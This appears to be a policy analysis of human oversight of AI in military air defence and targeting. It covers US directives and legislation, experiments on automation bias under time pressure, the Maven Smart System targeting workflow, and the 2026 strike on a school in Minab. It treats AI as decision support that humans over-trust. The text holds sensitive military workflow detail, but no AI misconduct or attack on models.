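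A commander may not know what a threshold of 0.9 means, so engineers should tell him the consequences of a setting, for example that it will miss one missile in 20 and fire on one friendly aircraft in 10,000 flights. Friendly fire this rare is hard to measure. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 flights without an error, which is not far short of the number the coalition flew in 2003. For errors this rare, the commander will have to rely partly on simulations and partly on caution.

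Software updates raise the same question of authority. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells agencies to make sure that no company can materially modify a system troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum mainly aims to keep suppliers from disabling or degrading such systems. An update that widens the speed range of a missile category by a few knots needs the same control, because it could let a battery fire at aircraft the commander never meant to include.

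### What the formal texts require

The main American policy, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has chosen.

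The directive requires the interface to be "readily understandable to trained operators", for example by showing which actions they will take and which the system will take. The interface must also give clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon must follow the law of war and the applicable rules of engagement. The weapon must complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended, or stop or prompt the operator for more input.

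If these rules had applied to the F/A-18 shootdown as Scharre describes it, the interface would have fallen short on the first two points, because it left the crew unaware of what "ready" would do. The Tornado case is less clear, because the crew could read the symbol but the symbol was wrong. The directive calls for technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit and explain, which might cover the criteria behind the symbol. But the interface clause gives no figure for how quickly an operator must understand a display or how often he must notice that it is wrong, so a programme could satisfy it with a display that crews read easily but trust too much.

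Some defensive systems are also exempt from the directive's most demanding check. Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before use, but not if it defends occupied bases or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, targets only equipment, and is supervised by an operator. A battery like the one that shot down the Tornado could plausibly qualify. The exemption has a good reason, since people may be too slow to stop a salvo of missiles, but both Patriot accidents happened in this kind of defence.

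*DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), held in AGORA's online archive of AI policies, also covers training. It requires certification that operators can use a system in line with the rules of engagement that apply or are reasonably likely to apply. The military services must also review their training periodically so that operators and commanders understand what the system can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes with it.

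Two international texts contain similar provisions. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is not legally binding. It asks states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits, make judgements that fit the situation, and reduce the risk of automation bias. A draft text from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons also calls for measures against automation bias among operators. Just Security reports that states were still discussing the draft in 2025, and that disagreement over how to define these weapons had delayed progress.

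The Tornado case shows why a general duty to train is not enough. The Patriot crew was fully trained, and its training had taught it to trust the system. A useful standard would require crews to practise with false classifications at roughly the rate they can expect in service. It would also require measuring how often crews catch them. Rare errors would have to appear more often in training than in service, or most crews would never practise with one.

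The directive also applies only to weapons. Software that proposes targets to a headquarters, as Israel's Lavender does, might therefore fall outside it even if its advice leads directly to a strike. According to Just Security, it is unclear where the directive would place AI agents that draw up courses of action for commanders. The Political Declaration covers military AI more broadly, including decision support, but it is not binding on states.

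### Changes under way in Washington

In its memorandum of 5 June 2026, the White House ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The update was still pending when Just Security published its analysis. The requirements above come from the 2023 version, so any later text would take precedence over them.

The memorandum calls for both faster adoption of AI and systems that people can monitor and correct. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary a week later to warn that a rushed revision could lead to friendly fire. He asked how the new version would prevent it, citing both autonomous weapons and targeting recommendations from decision support systems. He also suggested that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded system into hitting allied troops or civilians so that the host country would expel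 American forces.

Congress may put some of these requirements into law. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. The draft would require human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the system, manual control as a fallback, and enough monitoring data for the people in charge. Systems would have to operate within the rules of engagement and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. A central register would collect failures and near misses. The draft also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. When the article appeared, the draft had passed only the committee stage.

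The records could be especially valuable. After the Vincennes incident, investigators could compare the crew's memories with the system's tapes. After an error by a modern classifier, they would also need to know which criteria and threshold were in force, who had set them, and what the operator's screen showed. If crews reported the times they held fire and turned out to be right, a register of these near misses could reveal a faulty category before anyone was killed.

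Testing and enforcement will determine whether any of these rules change what crews see. The draft bill requires the Pentagon's operational test office to check that systems work in realistic conditions, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds. In October, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) described a congressional watchdog's finding that military AI projects do not always closely follow the department's existing guidelines. The projects the watchdog surveyed included weapons that recognise targets.

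The Pentagon's account of who is responsible leaves out the people who choose the settings. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official says that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself", and that under Directive 3000.09 a human has always been in the loop. The directive's 2023 text is less strict. It calls for appropriate human judgement and sets out how officials may approve weapons that select their own targets. Software cannot bear responsibility, as the official says, but an operator can fairly answer for a shot only if he knew what the system would do and had time to stop it. If a broad missile category or a forgotten automatic mode prevented that, responsibility lies higher up the chain, with whoever approved the setting.

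## How people use machine advice when time is short

The person making the final decision improves the outcome only if they can tell good advice from bad in the time they have. Researchers test this by measuring how often people accept correct advice and how often they accept incorrect advice.

### Measuring reliance

Suppose a machine advises on a choice between two answers, such as friend or enemy, and is right with probability p. The operator accepts right advice at rate a and wrong advice at rate b. With only two possible answers, he gives the right one whenever he rejects wrong advice, so:

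Accuracy of the pair = pa + (1 − p)(1 − b)

If the machine is right 90% of the time, and the operator accepts 95% of its correct advice and 60% of its wrong advice, the pair's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.895, slightly below the machine's 0.9 alone. In 1,000 cases, the operator corrects 40 of the machine's 100 errors but adds 45 by rejecting correct advice.

To beat the machine, the pair's accuracy must exceed p. Rearranging that condition gives:

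(1 − b) / (1 − a) > p / (1 − p)

The left side is the rate at which the operator rejects wrong advice divided by the rate at which he rejects correct advice, and the right side is the odds that the machine is correct. In the example, he rejects 40% of wrong advice and 5% of correct advice, which gives a ratio of eight, but the ratio needs to be more than nine.

| Machine's accuracy | Ratio the operator must exceed | If he catches half the machine's errors, the share of right advice he must stay below rejecting |
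|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 33% |
| 75% | 3 | 17% |
| 90% | 9 | 5.6% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.5% |

The more accurate the machine, the harder it is for a person to improve on it.

This condition gives all errors equal weight. If acting on wrong advice does k times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the required ratio falls to p / (k(1 − p)). If an operator reviews recommendations to fire, and shooting down a harmless aircraft is ten times as bad as letting a hostile one go, the ratio he needs drops from 9 to 0.9. He is then well worth having even though he lowers accuracy. If a missile is about to hit the ship, a mistaken veto may do more harm than a mistaken shot, which would put k below 1.

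### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues looked for both kinds of error in 236 future army officers at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets identified aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings and tail, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. They then received a recommendation, which the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

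In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. The two groups rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, 44.4% and 45.1%. Cadets also gave more weight to how well tested the adviser was. They changed 8.5% of their answers when the researchers described it as extensively tested and 4.6% when they described it as still being tested, while the public changed 11.7% and 11.4%. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets trust such systems more appropriately, and suggest that military education and exposure to AI may be the reason.

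The figures for rejecting right advice are doubtful. The cadets' percentages are based on 516 trials, which is about the number of all easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice confirmed the cadet's first answer. The advice was accurate in half of the advice conditions, so cadets received right advice in roughly 258 of these trials. The study reports 229 rejections, which would mean that cadets rejected right advice almost nine times out of ten. More probably, in most of those 229 trials the cadet had already given the right answer and kept it. The study therefore provides little evidence about algorithm aversion and little support for its finding that the two groups were equally averse.

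The result for wrong advice is more reliable. In an analysis limited to trials with wrong advice, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. But cadets were also better at the task. In practice rounds without a time limit, they scored 77%, while the public scored 52%, barely better than guessing between two answers. A person who is guessing has good reason to take advice, so the public may have switched more because they lacked skill, not because they trusted machines too much. The difference remained after adjustment for practice scores, but each score came from only five trials, too few to measure skill well.

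The three years between the surveys are a further problem, since people's experience of AI grew in that time. The groups also differed in nationality and in the proportion of women. The rate of switching is uncertain too, because the paper's tables give 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, while its text gives 6.5% and 11.6%. Cadets switched less by either count, so the study is fair evidence that they followed wrong advice less often than these civilians did. It only weakly supports the idea that their training was the cause, because it did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones.

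It also doesn't show how either group would use an accurate machine. Advice that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, so the best policy is to ignore it. An officer who ignored a system that was right 95% of the time would lose most of its benefit.

### When two do better than one

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People and AI together did better than people alone (Hedges' g = +0.64, measured in standard deviations), but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own (g = −0.23).

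The outcome depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = +0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI (g = −0.54). One team's experiments, which used the same interface for different tasks, show both patterns:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
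| Classifying bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. This explanation fits the formula, under which a reader of hotel reviews had to reject wrong advice more than 2.7 times as often as right advice to beat the AI. That is difficult for someone who can hardly tell a fake review from a real one.

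These results are awkward for a military buyer because they imply that people add least where the machine is strongest, which is also where the case for buying it is best. However, the experiments varied widely, and an average over crowdworkers, students and doctors cannot predict the result for a trained crew. Comparing the combination with the better of the person or the machine also assumes that the organisation is free to use the machine alone, which law or policy may forbid. If so, it is fairer to compare people using the machine with people working alone, and the machine improved their results.

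Newer work has found the same pattern with generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = +0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task. That finding is a correlation, and the researchers checked their agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. Still, it suggests giving the AI the parts it does better, rather than having both answer the whole question and one of them choose between the answers.

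### What a shorter clock changes

Time pressure can make people rely on a machine more or less, depending on whether they see its answer before forming their own. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), by Charvi Rastogi and colleagues, treats an AI's prediction as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. Participants saw the prediction at the start of each task, and those with more time moved further from wrong predictions. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), by Cao, Gomez and Huang, people answered first and then saw the AI's suggestion. More time after the suggestion made them more likely to follow it. The effect of time before the first answer depended on the task.

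In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out that the two results are consistent if hurried people stay with whichever answer came first. A rushed officer will tend to keep the machine's answer if the label "hostile" appears as soon as the track does, and his own if the label arrives after he has made up his mind.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023) measured how each order affects accuracy and time. In the second experiment, 316 people spent 20 minutes choosing medicines for imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules. The best medicine scored 1 and the second-best 0.5. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Half the participants worked with timers on the screen, including one that counted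 down from 60 seconds for each puzzle.

| When the advice appeared | Score, no timer | Score, timer | Seconds per puzzle, timer | Poor advice followed, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.66 | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| With the puzzle | 0.77 | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| After a first answer | 0.79 | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

Without a timer, people who saw the advice straight away followed 41% of the poor recommendations. The timer raised that to 59%, yet their scores hardly fell. Relying more on the machine was partly sensible, because the timer lowered the scores of people without advice much more. Advice raised scores by 11 points without a timer and 23 with one.

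Whether it is better under time pressure to see advice at once or to answer first depends on the work. In 20 minutes, a person who sees advice at once completes about 29 puzzles and earns about 22 points, while a person who answers first completes about 22 puzzles and earns about 17 points. Showing advice at once suits a clinic with a queue, where leaving a patient untreated is also a loss. It is less suitable for a decision to fire, where an error matters more than the number of cases completed.

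People differed consistently in how much they relied on the AI, and their behaviour in the first ten minutes predicted their behaviour in the next ten. The half who followed poor advice less often scored higher than both the AI and people without advice. The other half did not reliably beat the AI when the timer was running. The earlier experiment, which switched timers on and off for 159 people, had an unexpected problem. Participants who had worked against the clock kept up the faster pace after the timer disappeared.

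People under time pressure may rely more on machine advice without noticing. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports an experiment in which people assessed tissue samples with AI advice. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), average reliance rose from 0.49 without time pressure to 0.55 with it. Average confidence was almost the same, at 3.65 out of 5 without time pressure and 3.63 with it. These are small differences in simple averages, but they don't suggest that hurried operators would feel less confident.

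### Advice that arrives after the decision

Experiments that use puzzles about aliens don't involve expertise or information that arrives during the task. Mastrianni and colleagues tested 35 clinicians who treat serious injuries. Each listened to descriptions of 12 simulated patients and had to decide before a countdown ended whether the patient needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Some cases came with no AI support, some with a display that summarised the patient's data, and some with the summary followed by a recommendation. The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the summary and recommendation as with no support, and decisions took no longer. The summary alone brought no significant improvement.

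The recommendation often came too late to affect the decision, because it appeared when the spoken description ended and clinicians had usually chosen an answer by then. The system had a correct recommendation for 306 decisions. In 103 of these, clinicians had already moved on to the next patient. They switched from a wrong answer to the right one after seeing the recommendation in only 15 of the 306.

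The overall gain is puzzling because the fifteen corrections were less than 4% of the 408 decisions with recommendations, yet accuracy was at least eight percentage points higher than without support. Even before they saw a recommendation, clinicians chose the right answer 64% of the time, compared with 55% when they had only the summary. Chance may account for part of the gain, or clinicians may have listened differently when they expected a recommendation.

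The clinicians who stayed to see the advice went against it in 34% of decisions where it was right and 51% where it was wrong, a ratio of 1.5. By the test at the start of this discussion, they needed a ratio of about 3 to do better than the system, which was right three times out of four. Their final answers were right 61% of the time. Many had kept an earlier answer instead of weighing the advice and rejecting it, but the effect on the patient would have been the same.

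A designer could show the recommendation sooner, before the clinician settles on an answer. But the machine would then have less information and make more errors, and an early error would anchor the whole team to a wrong answer. Mastrianni and colleagues see this as a basic trade-off in emergencies, where the machine usually receives information no earlier than the people do.

Crews also need time to talk to each other. For *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 American ambulance clinicians, whose teams depend on a shared understanding of the scene. The clinicians worried that AI would interrupt their teams' coordination, miss the context and add steps to their work. Interviews show what people expect, which may differ from how they would behave. But the experiments above tested people working alone, so they could not detect what is lost when a paramedic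 reads a screen while a colleague is trying to tell him something.

### Answering before seeing the advice

The best-known remedy for over-reliance is to make people think first. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, calls designs that do this cognitive forcing. Such designs may require people to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, wait for the advice, or ask for it. In the paper's experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce carbohydrates. The AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

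| | No AI | AI with explanations | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forced designs more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people who had never seen the AI's suggestion still did far better on those meals. Overall accuracy barely changed, because people also made less use of the AI's good advice. If the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the figures imply that forcing lowered accuracy on the rest from about 72% to 67%. People also found the forced designs more complex.

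Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, found a similar trade-off when people judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with advice from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In one experiment, people answered first and saw the AI's judgement only if it disagreed with theirs. They followed less advice, both wrong and right, and did no better overall than people who saw the AI's judgement from the start. To be more accurate than this AI alone, people have to reject wrong advice at more than 12 times the rate at which they reject right advice, and answering first doesn't give them that ability.

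Answering before seeing the machine's advice does preserve an independent opinion. Kokje and colleagues describe earlier face-matching studies in which software combined separate ratings from people and algorithms. The combined ratings were more accurate than either alone, and in one study a single trained examiner and an algorithm together made no errors. A headquarters could use this method to rank photographs for further checking. It is less suited to a decision to fire, because a person must be responsible for the shot and an average of two ratings is not a person's decision.

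Answering before seeing the machine's advice does not always take longer. In Swaroop and colleagues' puzzles, it added 14 seconds under time pressure. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared the two orders for reading X-rays, and according to Swaroop and colleagues they took equally long. Fourteen seconds would have been a small part of the three minutes and 40 seconds that Captain Rogers had, but almost a quarter of the time available to the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

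### Slowing down only in doubtful cases

A system could save time by making people answer before they see its advice only when an error is likely. In Swaroop and colleagues' data, people who tended to over-rely on advice scored 55% on hard puzzles under time pressure when the advice came with the puzzle, and 70% when they had to answer first. On easy puzzles, answering first slowed them down without making them more accurate. The other participants gained little from answering first on either hard or easy puzzles. If an error is likely in one case in five and answering first takes 14 seconds longer, requiring it only in those cases adds an average of under three seconds per case.

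These figures come from an exploratory analysis. The researchers knew which puzzles were hard because they had written them, and they had made the hard ones look like the easy ones, so participants had no obvious cue to slow down. An air-defence system in service would instead have to flag its own doubtful cases, and it may give wrong advice with high confidence. *Deciding Fast and Slow* also tested a way of dividing time between cases, which has the same problem.

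Critiquing systems use disagreement between the operator and the machine as a trigger. This is more practical than a trigger based on difficulty, because it doesn't require estimating how difficult a case is. However, it would miss an error that the operator and the machine share, such as one that comes from the same transponder reply.

Delay is not always possible. Doubt about an approaching aircraft often lasts until the last minute, when a pause is most dangerous. A useful rule would consider both the doubt and the time remaining, and slow the operator down only when there would still be time to act effectively afterwards.

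### Deciding in advance

Crews can do some of the thinking before an emergency. They might agree that if a repeat query returns no military code, the operator removes the "F-14" label and tells the captain. During the emergency, the operator then has to recognise the condition and carry out the step, without weighing the machine's advice from scratch.

Research on stress gives some support to preparing steps in advance. Hou and colleagues cite a simulated heart emergency in which paramedics under high stress still performed well-rehearsed checklist actions, but their overall performance, communication and memory of the case got worse. People under stress are therefore more likely to carry out a prepared step than an improvised one, particularly if the prepared step requires little discussion.

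The same finding shows that preparation has limits. A checklist helps only after someone has recognised which one applies, and that judgement is part of the performance that suffered. Hou and colleagues also mention that ambulance protocol apps work poorly in unusual cases. A rule such as "fire at 20 miles if it has not answered" would be quick to follow but disastrous for an airliner whose pilots had not understood the warning. Prepared decisions are safest when they commit the crew to a check or a delay, because a mistaken check or delay is easier to reverse.

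Preparation also has to match when people actually decide. In about half of the trauma decisions, clinicians chose their first answer after hearing the ambulance report and the first vital signs, before the physical examination results. A check at the end of the case would have come after most of them had made up their minds.

### Practising with a system that fails

Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This is another reason to make the system's errors more common in training than in service. If a system is wrong once in 100 cases, about 60% of 50-case training sessions would contain no errors at that rate.

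But adding too many errors to training can do harm. The operator from the first example accepts 95% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice from a machine that is right 90% of the time. If training makes him generally suspicious, he might accept 90% and 50%. He would catch more errors, but the pair's accuracy would fall from 89.5% to 86%. If training instead teaches him to recognise a particular kind of failure, he might accept 95% of right advice but only 30% of wrong advice. Accuracy would rise to 92.5%, above the machine's own 90%. Crews need to practise on failures that have a visible sign, such as an identity based on a single old reading, and on sound advice that looks odd.

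People do not necessarily learn the right lesson from failure. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people played a naval battle game in which they commanded five aircraft. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use in defence, and another recommended how many to use in attack. Players had 30 seconds for each decision and saw their final score only at the end of the game, which lasted up to seven minutes.

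The advisers were imperfect. The defensive one tended to send several aircraft at once as soon as the enemy arrived, although players scored higher when they sent them later and gradually. After a bad game, players often changed the timing of their attacks, which mattered less, and left the faulty defence mostly unchanged. The study shows that a poor result at the end of an exercise may lead people to distrust the wrong adviser. It does not show that haste caused the mistake, because the time limit was the same throughout.

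An instructor should stop the replay at the wrong advice and ask what the operator could have seen at that moment. Exercises should also mix slow cases with fast ones, because Swaroop and colleagues' participants kept hurrying after the time pressure ended. To test the training, the instructor should score both kinds of error on cases the crew has not seen.

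## Headquarters decisions on targets and plans at high volume

A targeting headquarters may have hours or weeks for any one target, but it runs short of time because hundreds of others are waiting, whereas an air-defence crew is rushed by an approaching aircraft. A mistaken entry in the headquarters' queue looks much like the correct ones around it.

American headquarters now do much of this work in Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI into military operations. Palantir, a data-analysis company, became the main industrial partner after Google withdrew in 2018. Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) reports that the system had about 20,000 users in May 2025 and more than 100,000 by September 2026. The U.S. Army is preparing a standard eight-hour, hands-on course for its operators.

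### From sensor feed to strike order

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research centre CSIS, reconstructs the process from public demonstrations, company documents and Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The last column of the table is partly inference, because the Pentagon has not published everything its reviewers see.

| Step | What the reviewer sees | What has dropped out of view |
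|---|---|---|
| Fusing data | One map with symbols from many feeds | Any source that is not connected |
| Detecting objects | A yellow box around a possible target | Objects that the software missed |
| Nominating a target | A new entry in the targeting queue | Detections that nobody nominated |
| Building the file | Location, type, pictures and intelligence | The raw reports behind each label, and doubts recorded elsewhere |
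| Approving | The finished file and a request | How carefully earlier staff checked it |
| Matching a weapon | Ranked aircraft or launchers | Whether the target has changed since approval |

Fusing the data saves staff much of the work of collecting it. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, said that staff used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. In 2024, Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in its version of Maven. But a map built from that many sources looks complete, and a reviewer can't easily tell that another source is missing.

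Computer-vision models search satellite and drone pictures and label possible targets, and a person validates the labels. This catches false detections better than missed ones. The reviewer can check a label by looking at the marked object, but has to search the whole picture to find a missed launcher, which is the work the software is meant to save. Pentagon data from a 2024 news report cited by Air Force Times put Maven's accuracy at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. These figures describe older models.

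A correct detection can still lead to a mistaken attack. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were farm labourers driving home, that the friends died, and that he lost an arm (Shabibi, 2026, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*). The US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was in deciding who was inside.

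Nominating a target takes little effort. In a demonstration quoted in Truthdig's *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death*, the Pentagon's AI chief moved a detection into the targeting queue with three mouse clicks. Staff then use the software to help build the target's file. The information in it may be minutes old for a moving vehicle, but for a building it may depend on a label that an intelligence agency assigned years ago.

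Maven passes strike requests up the chain of command for approval. It also limits what each user can see by role and security clearance (Probasco 2024, *Building the Tech Coalition*). The officer who approves a strike may therefore see different evidence from the analyst who prepared the file.

An algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or launchers to strike a target, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can order the strike from the same screen and watch the result. If staff choose the weapon before final approval, the approving officer receives a plan that is ready to carry out, and asking for another look at the target delays everyone who worked on the plan.

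### Twenty people and two thousand

The most quoted evidence for Maven is that a targeting cell of about 20 people in Army exercises matched the performance of the cell, with more than 2,000 staff, that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison comes from Probasco, a researcher at CSET, who studied how the 18th Airborne Corps developed the system in those exercises, called Scarlet Dragon. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) repeats the comparison and dates the newer team's achievement to 2022.

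An exercise is easier than a war, because the targets are there for practice and nobody is trying to deceive the cell. The two headcounts may also cover different things. The first is the number of people in a cell, and the second is the number of staff who helped one. The newer cell also depended on software engineers and contractors, whom the figure of 20 appears to leave out. Probasco set out to explain how the Army built the software, and gives no error rate for either team. The comparison is good evidence of a large saving in labour, but it does not show whether the smaller team chose better or worse targets.

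Cukor's percentages suggest how much of the saving could have come from automating data gathering alone. If the 2,000 people in 2003 spent 3% of their time on analysis, their analysis was equivalent to the full-time work of 60 people. If software took over all the gathering, 60 people could do the same analysis. A team of 20 would have a third as much time to analyze each target, unless the software did some of the analysis too. Cukor was speaking loosely and about analysts in general, so this only illustrates that a hundredfold cut in staff can reduce the time people spend on analysis as well as on data gathering.

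Army leaders hope to go further and reach one thousand "high-quality decisions" in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that work equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

### The time left for each target

In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, an Anthropic language model built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day. That is a different claim, because helping to strike a target may mean only finding an aircraft to bomb it.

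Either way, the average time available for review is easy to work out:

Minutes per target = reviewers × hours worked × 60 / targets

If ten reviewers worked for 24 hours without a pause, 1,000 targets would each get 14.4 minutes of review (10 × 24 × 60 / 1,000). The Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed the targets, so ten is an assumption, and the result changes a great deal with the conditions.

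| Assumed conditions for 1,000 approved targets | Minutes per review |
|---|---|
| 50 reviewers, no pauses | 72 |
| 10 reviewers, no pauses | 14.4 |
| 10 reviewers, each working 12 hours | 7.2 |
| The same, with two people checking each target | 3.6 |
| The same, with one candidate rejected for each one approved | 1.8 |

The calculation also assumes that all the reviewing took place on the day of the attack. An opening attack usually draws on lists that staff have prepared well in advance. Ten people working eight hours a day could spend half an hour on each of 1,000 targets in just over six days. Lack of time therefore does little to justify rushed reviews of fixed sites such as bases and headquarters. Time is short for targets that turn up after the fighting starts, because reviewers can't work ahead.

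### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) puts the toll at more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Iranian state media put it at 168 children and 14 adults, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. The Pentagon has not released its findings, so the account below relies on satellite images and officials who spoke to journalists.

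The original error was in the intelligence. The school's site had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Satellite images examined by The New York Times (2026) show that a fence separating the building from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers were removed, and the site gained three public entrances, a painted sports field, and pink and blue walls. According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting, an American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. The building was still coded as a military target when the Defense Intelligence Agency passed it to Central Command.

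The missiles also struck a clinic. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reports that a wall had separated the site from the base since about 2024 and that the clinic opened in 2025. If planners had also listed the clinic as a target, the problem was larger than a single lost note.

The machine's role is less clear. The wrong label came from an agency's records, and a detection model may have played no part in it. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* takes that view, citing its sources. But officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI was one of several preventable failures. Some people at Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the intelligence on possible targets. Palantir said it is not responsible for the underlying data or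 for finding gaps in it. Both accounts can be true. Staff counted on a check that Palantir did not think it had promised, and they took the absence of a warning as a good sign, which is a form of automation bias known as an omission error.

Human validation also failed. People briefed on the preliminary inquiry said it had yet to establish who failed to verify the data, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. Analysts can compare new satellite pictures with old ones, but military experts told Semafor that it was unclear whether anyone had asked for this. Without it, a reviewer with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target. Wes Bryant, who advised the Pentagon on preventing civilian harm until 2025, told The Intercept (2026) that the strike was a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards". He also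 said that relying on outdated imagery was common.

The official process has been slow. Independent investigators gave Central Command their findings in April. An official blamed the later delay on failures that went back years and involved several layers of the system. In July, CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that leaders had still not ordered the intelligence review that normally follows such an error. The same week, members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). President Trump had blamed Iran in March, and by late September the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility.

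### What a date on the screen could have done

Suppose the file had read "naval facility, function last confirmed 2012" (the year is invented for this example). The date might have made a careful reviewer pause, but he could not have judged from it alone whether the entry was still correct, because most barracks are still barracks after fourteen years. The bare "1 hour" on a fog report confused people in Wright's convoy experiment in a similar way. If old imagery is as common as Bryant says, many files would have carried the same warning, and reviewers would soon have learned to ignore it.

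A date is more useful when it prompts a comparison. The file could show that the label is older than the latest picture and that nobody has compared the two since. In Minab, anyone who made that comparison would have seen the new walls and entrances. If 300 of 1,000 files had old labels and each comparison took ten minutes, the work would take 50 hours, or five hours for each of ten analysts, which a headquarters preparing a planned attack can spare.

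Dates would not have revealed the 2019 note, because a file can only show the age of what is in it. To find the note, the reviewer needed to know which databases nobody had searched. Showing ages would probably have helped in Minab if an old label had stopped the file until someone compared the pictures. Ages shown only in small print might well have changed nothing.

### Somalia before and after Maven

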